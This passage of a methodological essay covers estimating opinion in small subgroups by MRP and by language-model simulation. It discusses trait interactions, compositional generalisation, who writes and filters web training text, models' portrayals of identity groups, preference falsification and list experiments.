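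Whether the effects of traits add up also depends on the scale. Suppose support is 10% in the population, 3% among people with trait A and 4% among people with trait B. The traits are unrelated, so there is no double counting, yet the rule gives −3%. Statisticians therefore usually add on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of supporters to opponents, where the same sum gives about 1%. Near 50% the two scales nearly agree (the 44% above stays at 44%), but near 0 or 100% a cell can show an interaction on one scale and none on the other, so a claim that opinions are additive is incomplete without the scale.

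### Borrowing strength from similar cells

Survey researchers who have individual records but too few per cell usually use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). In *Bounding MrP*, Marbach (2026) calls it the dominant method for estimating opinion in areas such as US states or Swiss cantons, where a national survey reaches too few people for a direct estimate.

First, the researcher fits a multilevel model to the individual answers. With age and place as the traits, it could take the form

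$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(y_i=1)=\beta_0+\alpha^{\text{age}}_{a[i]}+\alpha^{\text{place}}_{p[i]}+\alpha^{\text{age:place}}_{a[i],p[i]},\qquad \alpha^{k}_{j}\sim N(0,\sigma_k^2)$$

The left side is the log-odds that person i supports the policy. The right side adds together an overall level, a shift for the person's age group, a shift for the place, and an interaction term for the combination of the two. The model is multilevel because it treats the shifts of each kind as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data.

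The common distribution produces partial pooling, in which the estimate for a cell falls between the cell's own survey result and the value that the rest of the model predicts for it. On the simpler percentage scale, the weight on the cell's own result is roughly

$$\frac{n}{n+s^2/\tau^2}$$

where n is the number of respondents in the cell, s² the variance of individual answers, and τ the typical distance between a cell's true support and its predicted value. For a yes-or-no question with opinion near 50%, s² is 0.25. If τ is 5 points, s²/τ² is 100.

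In the example of young rural people, true support is 34% and the additive prediction is 44%. If the survey finds exactly 34% support among those it reaches, the pooled estimate is 35% with 900 of them in the survey, 39% with 100, and 43% with 10. Pooling protects against flukes in small samples, but it also hides real interactions in them.

In the second step, poststratification, the researcher weights each cell's estimate by the cell's share of the area's population in the census. If a rural district is 30% young, and the model estimates support at 39% among its young people and 42% among the rest, the district's estimate is 0.3 × 39% + 0.7 × 42% ≈ 41%.

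When a cell has no respondents, its own result gets zero weight and MRP returns the additive prediction of 44%, because the interaction term for an unobserved combination stays at its average of zero. A careful MRP analysis widens the uncertainty, here to about 10 points either side even if everything else is known exactly. But that margin comes from the interactions in the cells the survey reached, so it is right only if the empty cell is like them. Nothing in the data supports that assumption when a cell is empty because its members are unusual or refuse to talk to pollsters.

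A model estimates a three-trait cell, such as young rural Catholics, more accurately if it includes two-trait interactions, because it can then learn how youth and rural life combine from all young rural people and apply the result to the Catholics among them. *Reevaluating Machine Learning for MRP* notes that a model of this kind captures only the interactions the researcher explicitly includes, and that leaving out important ones worsens the estimates.

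Researchers disagree about how well MRP works. The political scientists Matt Buttice and Ben Highton, in a note that Gelman (2013) published on his blog, report that its accuracy for US states varies widely when the national survey has about 1,500 respondents. They add that a researcher who lacks the true values can hardly tell a good set of estimates from a bad one. Estimating a single cell is harder than estimating a state, because a state estimate averages over many cells whose errors partly cancel.

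### When the census lacks the joint counts

Poststratification also requires the number of people in each cell, which is often unavailable. To protect privacy, census offices include only a few traits in each detailed table for small areas, and most never ask about party, which predicts opinion better than most traits they do ask about. A common fix is to assume that the traits are independent, or to borrow their correlation from a national survey. Marbach instead computes the range of estimates that the published tables allow, by searching all possible joint counts for the lowest and highest results.

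The missing counts matter only if the traits interact. Suppose half of a canton's people are women and 30% support party X. If sex and party each shift opinion by a fixed number of points, the canton's average depends only on those two shares, not on how many of the party's supporters are women. But if women who support party X are a further 10 points less favourable, the average also depends on their share of the canton. That share could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, which moves the average by up to 3 points.

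Marbach tested the bounds on four Swiss referendums in 26 cantons, where the estimates could be checked against the actual votes. The census gave the joint distribution of age, sex and education, and election results gave party shares separately. When the model included no interactions between party and the other traits, the bounds were 1.6 points wide on average. In three of the four referendums, any set of estimates within the bounds was more accurate than a standard MRP weighted by the census traits alone. When Marbach allowed party to interact with age, sex and education, the average width was 4.6 points.

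The result is encouraging for estimates of cantons, but it doesn't extend to the cells, because the bounds are calculated with the model's estimate of opinion in each cell held fixed and only the number of people in it varied. The same gap in the census affects silicon sampling. A researcher who wants simulated respondents in the right proportions of age, education and party needs joint counts that may not exist, and has to assume any that are missing.

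### How large interactions are

Evidence from voting shows that some interactions between traits are large enough for these difficulties to matter in practice. Ghitza and Gelman (2013), in *Deep Interactions with MRP*, estimated turnout and vote choice in the 2004 and 2008 US presidential elections for subgroups defined by several demographic and geographic traits at once. Their model included many interactions and revealed subtler patterns than simpler methods could find. FORRT's *Deep Interactions with MRP*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one preregistered attempt to replicate the work, on the 2008 election. The attempt reproduced the general pattern of income and voting, but particular states came out differently, which gives some reason for caution about the model's finer-grained estimates.

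*Wanna know what happened in 2016?* (Gelman, 2018) presents an analysis by Rob Trangucci and colleagues of YouGov's polls from before the 2016 election. The gap between men's and women's votes widened with age, and in most states it was larger among the least and the most educated than among people in the middle. Under a purely additive rule, the gap would be the same at every age and level of schooling. So a forecaster who knew only how women vote and how older people vote would misjudge how older women vote.

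Presidential vote choice is not a typical survey question, and a pattern that stands out in a graph may amount to only a few points per subgroup. On US survey questions more broadly, the effects of individual traits are nearly additive in subgroups that combine them, but not in language models' simulations of those subgroups.

Epidemiologists use multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA) to measure how much of the difference between groups defined by combinations of traits is additive. The analyst assigns each person to a stratum, a full combination of traits such as sex, race and income band, and fits a multilevel model twice. The first fit includes only the strata and measures how far apart their averages are. The second adds the single traits as ordinary predictors, and any remaining variation among strata is due to interactions.

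Age and place would account for all the variation among the four cells in the population above with no interaction, but they account for half of it in the other population. The method also measures how much of the total variation in individual answers lies between cells. This share is only 2 or 3% in both populations, because every cell contains many supporters and many opponents. A person's cell is therefore a poor guide to her own opinion, but the cells still differ in their level of support, which ranges from 34% to 59% in the second population.

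A MAIHDA result describes strata on average. Even if single traits account for 95% of the variation, one stratum could still depart from the additive prediction by 15 points. The method also uses partial pooling, which pulls the estimated interaction towards zero in strata with few members. An estimate near zero in a stratum with ten members is therefore weak evidence that the true interaction is small.

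Researchers often call these strata intersectional, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, but her work concerns how institutions that treat race and sex as separate matters overlook the discrimination that Black women face. An interaction effect is a number that depends on the survey question and the scale, and its size neither confirms nor refutes Crenshaw's account. Black women's answers to a question could equal the sum of a race difference and a sex difference even if their treatment at work was unlike that of either Black men or white women. Age and car ownership could also interact strongly without any injustice.

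### When a learner can extrapolate to an unseen combination

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem as compositional generalisation. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proves conditions under which a learner trained on some combinations of attributes can correctly predict the rest. Its running example is a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. The learner is trained on three of the four combinations, and the fourth, a waterbird on land, appears only in the test.

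The theorems assume that the data follow an additive energy distribution. For an observation x and attributes z₁ to z_m, this means

$$p(x\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z(z)}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i(x,z_i)\Big)$$

Each attribute has its own function Eᵢ, called an energy, which is low when x suits that attribute. The factor Z(z) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Mahajan and colleagues work with continuous data such as images, but the formula can also be applied to opinions. If x is an answer to a survey question and z is a person's traits, each trait adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between any two answers, so whole distributions compose additively on the log-odds scale.

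Suppose the learner's own predictions have this form too, and match the truth exactly for every combination in training. Mahajan and colleagues prove that they are then also exact for every combination in what they call the discrete affine hull of the training set. A combination belongs to the hull if adding and subtracting training combinations, with weights that sum to one, reproduces its attributes. For young rural people, the recipe is

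young rural = young urban + older rural − older urban.

Youth and rural life each appear once on the right side, and everything else cancels. Applying this to the log-odds in the table's column without an interaction gives the correct 44%. In the column with an interaction, it gives 59% instead of the correct 34%. This 25-point error is larger than the 10-point interaction because the other cells shifted in the opposite direction to keep the totals fixed.

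Mahajan and colleagues also prove that extrapolation beyond the hull is impossible in general. If the training data contain only young rural people and older urban people, no method can predict the values of young urban people, because the data can't separate the effect of age from the effect of place.

If m traits take d values each, the hull of 2c(md + d log d) randomly drawn combinations contains all dᵐ combinations with probability above 1 − 1/c, provided d is large enough. Ten traits with ten values each make ten billion combinations, and by this formula about 4,900 randomly drawn ones would suffice 95% of the time.

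The economy depends on leaving interactions out. The seven traits by which Rennard and Xypolopoulos sorted Pew's respondents have 31 categories between them and form 21,600 cells. An additive rule needs one baseline and 24 differences from it, so 25 well-chosen cells would determine the rest. Each layer of interactions raises the number:

| Interactions that the rule allows | Cells needed, at the least |
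|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Between any two traits | 265 |
| Between any two or three traits | 1,555 |
| Between any number of traits | 21,600 |

In the last row, every cell needs its own data, so extrapolation is impossible. Anyone who predicts an unseen cell therefore assumes that interactions between traits are absent, or at least small, above some level.

Experiments suggest that ordinary training doesn't find the additive solution by itself. Mahajan and colleagues removed one combination at a time from standard datasets and measured accuracy on the combination the classifier handled worst. On the bird photographs, a classifier with standard training averaged 43%. One built to be additive and then adjusted for the missing combination averaged 79%, compared with 86% when nothing was missing. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the figures in the same order were 8%, 59% and 75%.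 The additive design therefore helped a lot on real data, which may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but it didn't fully replace the missing examples. The classifiers only had to recognise attributes from a picture or text, which is much easier to check than a prediction of the opinions of people nobody has asked.

The guarantee applies to a language model only if both people's opinions and the model's predictions are additive in the traits. Next-token training does not enforce additivity in the predictions. A model could match the text for every combination of traits it has seen and still give an arbitrary answer for an unseen one, since no training passage would penalise the error. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether models combine traits additively when a prompt names several.

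The theorem also requires the model to have the observed cells exactly right. As the previous section showed, even a model trained on unlimited text learns the views of a cell's writers, which may differ from those of its members. The recipe carries these errors into its estimate for the unobserved cell. If the text overstates support by 5 points among young urban people and older rural people, and understates it by 5 among older urban people, the estimate for young rural people will be about 15 points too high.

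## Measurements of who writes the text and who is written about

How much error text introduces into an estimate depends on who wrote the text. Sceptics usually name four kinds of people whom training text underrepresents: people who read and write little, people in rural areas, people who don't speak English, and people in groups defined by several traits at once. The evidence is strong for some of these and thin for others, mainly because web pages rarely include information about their authors.

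### People who are offline or cannot write

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, which leaves 2 billion who can't post anything on it (ITU, 2026). The share online is 82% among urban residents and 63% among rural residents, and 79% among men and 74% among women. The difference by country income is larger, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries.

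Rural people in poor countries are the least likely to be online. ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) put their internet use at 14%. Offline people can't write on the web, so this figure is an upper limit on f, the writing share in Manski's bounds. Even if all 14% wrote candidly about a policy, the possible range for support in the whole group would be 86 percentage points wide. ITU has since revised its worldwide estimate for 2025 upwards, and the rural figure may also be too low, but doubling it to 28% would still leave a range of 72 points.

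In rich countries, by contrast, 94% of the population is online, and urban residents are only about 1.1 times as likely as rural ones to use the internet, according to ITU's 2025 figures. Most rural Americans could therefore write on the web, but figures on access don't measure how many do, or how the opinions of those who do compare with their neighbours'. The claim that text leaves out rural people is therefore well supported for poor countries but only plausible for rich ones.

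People who can't write leave no text of their own, even with a good internet connection. About 88% of the world's population over 15 can read and write, according to To Vima (2026), a Greek newspaper reporting UNESCO's figures. *International Literacy Day, 8 September 2026* (2026), from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, reports that at least 739 million people lacked basic literacy in 2024, about 466 million of them women.

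In the UNESCO data behind these figures, presented in Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026), adults are counted as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about daily life. Someone who meets this standard may still be unable to fill out a job application. Low skills are common in richer countries too. In an international survey of adult skills, one in five adults in the participating countries could manage only simple texts or basic arithmetic, according to the trade publication The Educator. The survey measured reading rather than writing, but people who struggle with a long text are unlikely to publish many of their own.

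### Languages

W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026, although far fewer than half of the world's people speak it. Spanish was next at 6.0%, then German at 5.9%. A count of websites gives a small shop's site the same weight as a newspaper's, and it can miss the extra languages on a multilingual site. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, averaging five languages each, so English may hold a smaller share of pages than of sites.

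Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that developers often use for training, publishes counts of its pages by language. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* (2026) compares the counts for a recent crawl with numbers of native speakers. Software compiled the comparison and nobody has audited it, so its figures are rough. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers, or 0.8% of the world's population, but only 0.0127% of the pages, about a sixtieth of a proportional share. Amharic has about 35 million speakers, or 0.4% of the population, but only 0.0046% of the pages, about a ninetieth of a proportional share. The title's total of 1.7 billion is harder to check, because the table gives speaker numbers for only 7 of the 122 languages it counts.

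Some languages don't appear in such tables at all, because Common Crawl's language detector recognises only 160 of the thousands of languages people speak, according to Vaughan (2025), an engineer there. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented and asks volunteers to submit addresses of pages in other languages. Vaughan reports that 67 people had contributed about 4,700 addresses, a small addition to an archive that collects billions of pages.

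The shortage of text in these languages is therefore real, but it is less certain how much it hides their speakers' opinions, since many of them also write in English. Those who do have probably spent longer in school than those who don't, so their English writing is a doubtful guide to the others' opinions.

### Why text seldom records its author's traits

A web page shows its language but usually not its author's age, sex, race or income. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, worked around this by collecting pages where website owners introduce themselves. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for English pages whose addresses contained words such as "about-me" or "bio", and found them on 10.3 million websites. They used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and country.

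Three-quarters of the websites belonged to organisations. This matters for simulating survey respondents because a firm's description of its products doesn't represent any respondent. Among the 2.6 million individuals, creative and media work was the most common occupation, with 1.1 million websites, compared with 365,000 for computing and 308,000 for teaching and library work. The categories overlap because people often named several roles. Most of the websites that Lucy and colleagues could place in a country were American or British.

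AboutMe doesn't measure race or gender, because few website owners state either and guessing from other clues would have mislabelled some people. As a result, even this unusually detailed dataset can't show how much text Black women or older rural women write. It also leaves out people who post on forums and social media but have no website. Text may well underrepresent intersectional groups, but AboutMe provides no count that would test this.

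Missing labels can cause an identification failure even when many members of a group write. Suppose 1,000 Black Republicans each write one post about taxes, and only 20 mention both their race and their party. The other 980 posts influence what the model predicts people will write about taxes, but they don't explicitly link those opinions to Black Republicans. A prompt that names both traits can draw directly only on the 20 posts, and the people who wrote them may have mentioned their race and party because they disagree with most Black voters or with most Republicans. If the other 980 posts contain no other clues to who wrote them, the text would be the same if white Democrats had written them, so it doesn't identify which group holds those opinions.

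Text is rarely completely anonymous. A name, a dialect, a mention of a town or the forum where a post appears can hint at who wrote it. A model could use these hints to connect opinions with groups, but it is uncertain how well they work for combinations of traits, because someone who lives in a mostly rural county and posts on a forum used mostly by young people may be neither rural nor young.

### What filters remove

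Before training, developers discard much of the text that a web crawl collects. They often filter for quality with a classifier trained to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to, from random web pages. They then favour pages that the classifier scores as similar to the reference. This filtering reduces the share of the training text that comes from any group whose writing looks unlike the reference.

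In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and others tested the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 on American high school newspapers. According to Lucy and colleagues' summary, the filter was more likely to rate text as high quality if it came from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. School newspapers are a useful test because they have similar purposes everywhere, although teenagers write them.

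Lucy and colleagues then tested ten filters on their 10.3 million websites. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth of pages, a filter modelled on GPT-3's kept 38% of the pages of people who called themselves correspondents. When they instead removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, the same filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. DeepMind's filter for its Gopher model, a set of simple rules about length, repetition and symbols, removed 38% of illustrators' pages and 16% of counsellors'.

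One program for detecting English removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because these programs misread foreign names and give lower scores to pages that mix languages. People who write in English from a country where it isn't the main language can therefore be missing from English training text.

Other results fit the sceptical argument less well. Most filters favoured individuals over organisations, and the Gopher rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages compared with 28.3% of organisations'. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was weak, and a country's scores had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product. A website's topic often predicted its score better than its owner's location did. Filters thus change the mix of authors mostly by favouring some subjects, such as news, over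 others, such as home repairs.

Lucy and colleagues tested filters from models released up to 2023 and applied them one at a time, whereas developers combine several. They also note that developers of prominent commercial models often don't document their filtering well enough for anyone to repeat it, so the effect on current models is hard to estimate. But filtering is easier to correct than a lack of writing, because the discarded pages still exist and a developer who wants more text from home inspectors can put them back.

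### Outsiders' descriptions and members' own

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that when a text explicitly names a group, its author is at least as likely to be an outsider as a member. A model told to speak as a blind person might therefore draw on what sighted people imagine about blindness. Wang and colleagues didn't count how many such texts were written by outsiders, but they tested the argument's predictions about models' answers.

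They chose 16 identities in the United States:

- by race: Black, white and Asian people
- by gender: women, men and non-binary people
- by race and gender together: Black women, Black men, white women and white men
- by age: baby boomers, millennials and Generation Z
- by disability: people with ADD or ADHD, people with impaired vision, and people without disabilities

For each identity, the researchers recruited 100 members and 100 outsiders through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, for a total of 3,200 participants. Members answered as themselves, and outsiders answered as they thought a member would. Four models also gave 100 answers per identity to each question: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. The prompt told the model to speak from the perspective of a person with that identity living in America.

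One question was what it is like to be a member of a given group in American society today. Two political questions covered subjects on which people in the relevant groups differ most, such as immigration or gun regulation. Some participants also rephrased messages positively or judged whether they were toxic. All answers were free text. Participants then placed their own answers on a five-point scale, and GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers.

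Wang and colleagues used six measures to compare each model's answers with those of group members and outsiders. Two measures used overlap in wording, two used numerical representations of meaning, and two used the five-point scale. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table lists the identities for which the model was significantly closer to outsiders in most comparisons on at least one kind of question, with the number of comparisons that had this result.

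| Identity in the prompt | Life in America (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | no majority | 27 |
| Woman | no majority | 26 |

If a model resembled members and outsiders equally, about one comparison in 40 would come out this way by chance, so the counts are far too high to be accidental. The results aren't independent, though, because the six measures score the same answers. The toxicity and rephrasing tasks showed no such pattern.

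The answers can be crude. When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem arises when outsiders mention an identity more often than the people who have it. White Americans seldom mention being white, and other people often discuss non-binary and visually impaired people.

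It is less clear how much this matters for estimating opinions. In many cases, members' and outsiders' answers didn't differ significantly, so a model could be closer to the outsiders without being far from the members. The clearest differences between the two were for Black people and Black women, neither of whom appears in the table. The members in the study were also people who take online surveys and write paragraphs for pay. Comparing the models with members who are offline or rarely write might have given worse results for the models, or just different ones.

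Wang and colleagues then replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names that are common in particular groups, such as Darnell Pierre. With a few exceptions, this brought the models' answers closer to those of Black men and women, but it helped less for white people. The training text and the model stayed the same, so at least part of the original error was an elicitation failure. Names may work better because they appear beside text that their owners wrote, whereas a label often appears in text about the group. No first name indicates impaired vision, so names can't help with some of the people the models portrayed worst.

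In the experiment, models also gave less varied answers than people. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't fix this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's sentences stopped making sense, yet by three of four measures its answers were still less varied than people's.

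Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowness to training that rewards the most likely text, and expect it to persist in newer models trained the same way. That explanation is doubtful, because a model minimises its penalty in next-token training by matching how often different continuations occur, including rare ones. All four models had also been through further training after that stage, which could have caused the lack of variety, as Wang and colleagues suggest for the GPT models. The lack of variety therefore isn't evidence that the original text lacked it. The experiment used models from 2023, so it didn't test the prediction about newer ones.

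### Few authors, no authors, and only descriptions

A group that writes little may have a few authors, appear only in what others write, or be absent from the text. These situations limit an estimate of the group's values in different ways, though sceptics tend to treat them alike.

When a few members of a group write, their text contains some evidence of the group's opinions, but the opinions of members who don't write can't be determined from it. This is the case for Amharic speakers and for rural people in most rich countries.

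If no one in a subgroup wrote any of the training text, the text alone is consistent with any level of support for a value within that subgroup, from 0 to 100%. Women over 65 who can't read and live in a particular rural district, for example, may well include no authors, even though the larger groups they belong to do. An estimate for such a subgroup has to come from people who share some of its traits, together with an assumption about how those traits combine.

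If only outsiders write about a group, their text reflects what they believe or choose to report about it. Suppose 55% of herders in one district and 95% in another distrust a vaccination campaign. A visiting journalist might write of both that "herders here distrust the campaign", and a model trained only on her articles couldn't recover the difference. Outsiders may also keep repeating a stereotype after the group's opinions have changed.

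People with little literacy depend on others to record their views, so the kind of text that describes them matters more than how often the web mentions them. An interview transcript preserves the words of someone who can't write, although the interviewer decided whom to ask. A survey whose interviewers read the questions aloud can reach a random sample of people who can't write. The weakest evidence is a passing remark by someone who has never met a member of the group.

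### Whether a small share is enough text

Defenders of simulation can reply that a tiny share of a very large corpus is still a lot of text. Common Crawl (2026) reports that its June 2026 crawl holds 2.10 billion pages. If Amharic's share was about 0.0046%, as in the crawl that Keenable quotes, roughly 97,000 of those pages are in Amharic. If they averaged about 340 words, like the English pages that Lucy and colleagues sampled, they would contain some 33 million words. Other crawls, books and newspapers add more.

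That is a substantial amount for learning a language, but estimating opinion on a particular question requires pages that address it. Suppose one page in a thousand does, each by a different person, and that these writers are a random sample of the group, which is a generous assumption. If opinion is evenly divided, the 95% margin of error would be as follows.

| Source of the text | Pages in the crawl | Pages on the question | Margin of error |
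|---|---|---|---|
| A group that writes 1% of all pages | 21,000,000 | 21,000 | ±0.7 points |
| Gujarati | 267,000 | 267 | ±6 points |
| Amharic | 97,000 | 97 | ±10 points |
| A cell that writes 2% of the Amharic pages | 1,900 | 2 | too few to estimate |

The figure of one page in a thousand is a guess, and a much-debated question could attract many more. Still, the reply holds for large groups, where a 1% share is ample, but fails for narrow cells, because dividing the text by language, trait and question leaves almost nothing. A model can supplement those two pages with text from similar people, but the result then depends on how similar they are.

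Margins of error widen when some writers produce much more text than others. If a tenth of a group's writers produce four-fifths of its text, the effective number of writers is less than a sixth of the actual number, according to the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for unequal weights. With 97 writers on the question, the margin would grow from 10 percentage points to about 25.

More crawls could narrow these margins but wouldn't remove the error due to selection. If the few Amharic speakers who write about a policy are 20 points more favourable to it than the many who don't, estimates from the text will overstate support by nearly 20 points, whether there are 97 relevant pages or 97,000.

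## Evidence on the gap between stated and held views

If everyone in a group writes, Manski's bounds narrow to a single number, but that number is right only if people write what they think. Suppose all 1,000 residents of a town post about a plan to close the mine that employs many of them. Privately, 500 favour closing it, but to avoid angering their neighbours, 200 of them write that they oppose it. A model that learned this text perfectly would put support at 30% instead of 50%.

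### Falsification and silence

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a preference other than one's own because of social pressure. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia-style entry *preference falsification*, he calls the distribution of people's genuine preferences "private opinion" and the distribution of the preferences they convey in public "public opinion". Posts that people make under their own names reflect public opinion in this sense.

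In the 1970s, the German pollster and political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a related process that she called the spiral of silence. People who believe their view is unpopular fear isolation and keep quiet, which makes the view look rarer than it is and discourages more of the people who hold it. Suppose a town is evenly split, and 80% of one side speak up but only 40% of the other. Among those who speak, 67% support the louder side. If this discourages half of the quieter side's speakers, the figure rises to 80%, although nobody has changed their mind.

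A group's text can misrepresent its views because some members falsify their opinions and others withhold sincere ones. The spiral of silence can distort the text even in a group where every member writes, because a person who writes a lot about football may still say nothing about the mine.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort a survey answer only when they have an audience in mind, believe it can at least roughly infer their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect some bad consequence if they don't give that answer. The audience may be an interviewer, a spouse, the government or the respondents themselves.

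The same conditions plausibly apply to online writing, and a miner who posts under her own name may meet all four. If she uses a pseudonym, she has less to fear from her neighbours, so she might be more candid than in an interview, but she might also exaggerate to please her readers. The direction of the error can therefore depend on where people write, which differs between groups.

### What a reported share leaves open

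Let π be the share of a group who hold a view, h the share of holders who hide it, and c the share of non-holders who falsely claim it. The reported share m is then

$$m = \pi(1-h) + (1-\pi)\,c$$

The first term counts holders who report their view, and the second counts non-holders who misreport. Three quite different towns can all report 30% support for closing the mine:

| True support (π) | Supporters who hide it (h) | Opponents who claim to support it (c) | Reported support (m) |
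|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| 12.5% | 0% | 20% | 30% |

The reported share gives one equation with three unknowns, and any true share from 0 to 100% fits it. If the posts contain no other sign of who is being candid, the true share cannot be identified from them.

Misreporting also distorts comparisons between groups, even if both groups are equally candid. Suppose a quarter of the people who hold a view in each group hide it. If 60% of one group and 20% of the other hold the view, only 45% and 15% will report it, so a true difference of 40 points appears as 30. If the groups also differ in candour, the reported difference can disappear or change sign.

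### How researchers estimate hidden views

Researchers can ask the same question in different settings, randomly assigning some people to an interviewer and others to a form they complete alone. If the interviewed group gives more respectable answers, the interviewer's presence probably influenced them. The comparison doesn't show how many people also misrepresent their views on the form.

Another method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, each respondent secretly rolls a die and says yes if it shows 1, no if it shows 6, and otherwise answers truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is sincere, but the die fixes both h and c at one-sixth. If 36.7% of people say yes, the equation above gives a true share of 30%. Misreporting therefore adds only noise to the estimate when its rates are known, but nobody knows the rates for web text.

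Political scientists most often use the list experiment. Suppose researchers survey 2,000 people in a region where half of residents secretly want the mine closed. They randomly give half the sample a list of three harmless statements and the other half the same list plus "the mine should close". Each person says how many of the statements she agrees with, but not which ones. The results might be:

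| Statements agreed with | Three-statement list | Four-statement list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% |
| 4 | – | 5% |
| Average | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Because people were randomly assigned to the lists, the two groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The difference of 0.50 in the averages therefore means that about 50% of people want the mine closed. If only 30% say so when asked directly, the estimated gap is 20 percentage points.

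This calculation assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) warns that violating either assumption can bias the estimate. In the example, 5% of people given the longer list agree with everything on it, so reporting four would reveal their view of the mine. If they all reported three instead, the estimate would fall to 45%.

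The method is also imprecise. The 95% margin of error here is about 8 points, compared with 2 points if all 2,000 people answered a direct question. In a cell of 30 people, with 15 given each list, the margin would be more than 60 points.

### How large the gap is

Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment conducted through 2017 and found 487. They analysed the 264 that had a direct question for comparison and where the researchers had expected misreporting in a particular direction. The table shows the average difference between the direct answer and the list estimate, including corrections from the *Errata* to their paper. A positive number means people claimed the view or behaviour too often when asked directly.

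| Topic | Studies | Average gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| Criticism of authoritarian regimes | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Voting in an election | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |

Gaps were typically below 10 points, and Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no sign that people were hiding prejudice. These results challenge the assumption that people routinely lie about sensitive subjects. But the averages depend on the quality of the list experiments, and several researchers told Blair and colleagues that they hadn't published experiments that found nothing. The figures also describe survey answers, and the gap could be larger or smaller in what people post online.

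The gap varies between populations. One study estimated that people understated vote selling by 24 points, while another estimated that they overstated it by 5. People in autocracies commonly overstate their support for the regime, and a model trained on text written under such a regime could easily treat support expressed out of fear as real approval.

There is less evidence about subgroups within one country. Blair and colleagues expect misreporting to differ between groups, since some circles hide racist views and others flaunt them. But they calculate that a list experiment is unlikely to detect such a difference unless the difference or the sample is very large. They also couldn't isolate the effect of having an interviewer, because researchers tended to study particular topics with particular kinds of survey.

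In small subgroups, a list experiment can add more error than the bias it is meant to remove. According to the *Errata*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is more accurate than a direct question only if misreporting exceeds 5.6 percentage points. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so for 100 people it would be about 18 points, which is larger than any of the average gaps in the table.

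### Asking a model again

A researcher who doubts a simulated answer might ask the same model many times, reword the question or consult several models. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study classification, where models label items such as online comments as toxic or not, and the researcher wants to know what share is truly toxic. They prove that agreement among labels collected in these ways can't by itself determine that share.

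Let θ be the true share and p(u) the frequency with which a pattern of labels u occurs, for instance "three models say toxic and one says not". This frequency mixes the patterns for toxic items, q₁, with those for harmless items, q₀:

$$p(u) = (1-\theta)\,q_0(u) + \theta\,q_1(u)$$

To prove this, suppose the labels have nothing to do with toxicity, so that q₀ and q₁ both equal p. The equation then holds for every θ from 0 to 1. Adding models and prompts makes the patterns longer, but the same choice still works. It also works if we assume that toxic items get at least as many "toxic" labels as harmless ones do, because that allows for equality.

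As a result, 95% confidence intervals can't be both reliable and informative here. To contain the true share 95% of the time, whatever the truth is, they must cover the whole range from 0 to 100% in at least nine samples out of ten.

Outside calibration changes this. Suppose a separate check shows that a model flags at least a share a of toxic items and clears at least a share b of harmless ones. If it flags a share w of all items, then

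$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{w+b-1}{b}\right) \le \theta \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{w}{a}\right)$$

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer illustrate this with 1,000 items, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the items, including 79.5% of the toxic ones, and correctly passed over 87.1% of the rest. If we treat these two rates as minimums, the true share of toxic items is between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the rates widens the range to 46.8% to 74.4%. If we treat the rates as exact, the misreporting equation gives 65%.

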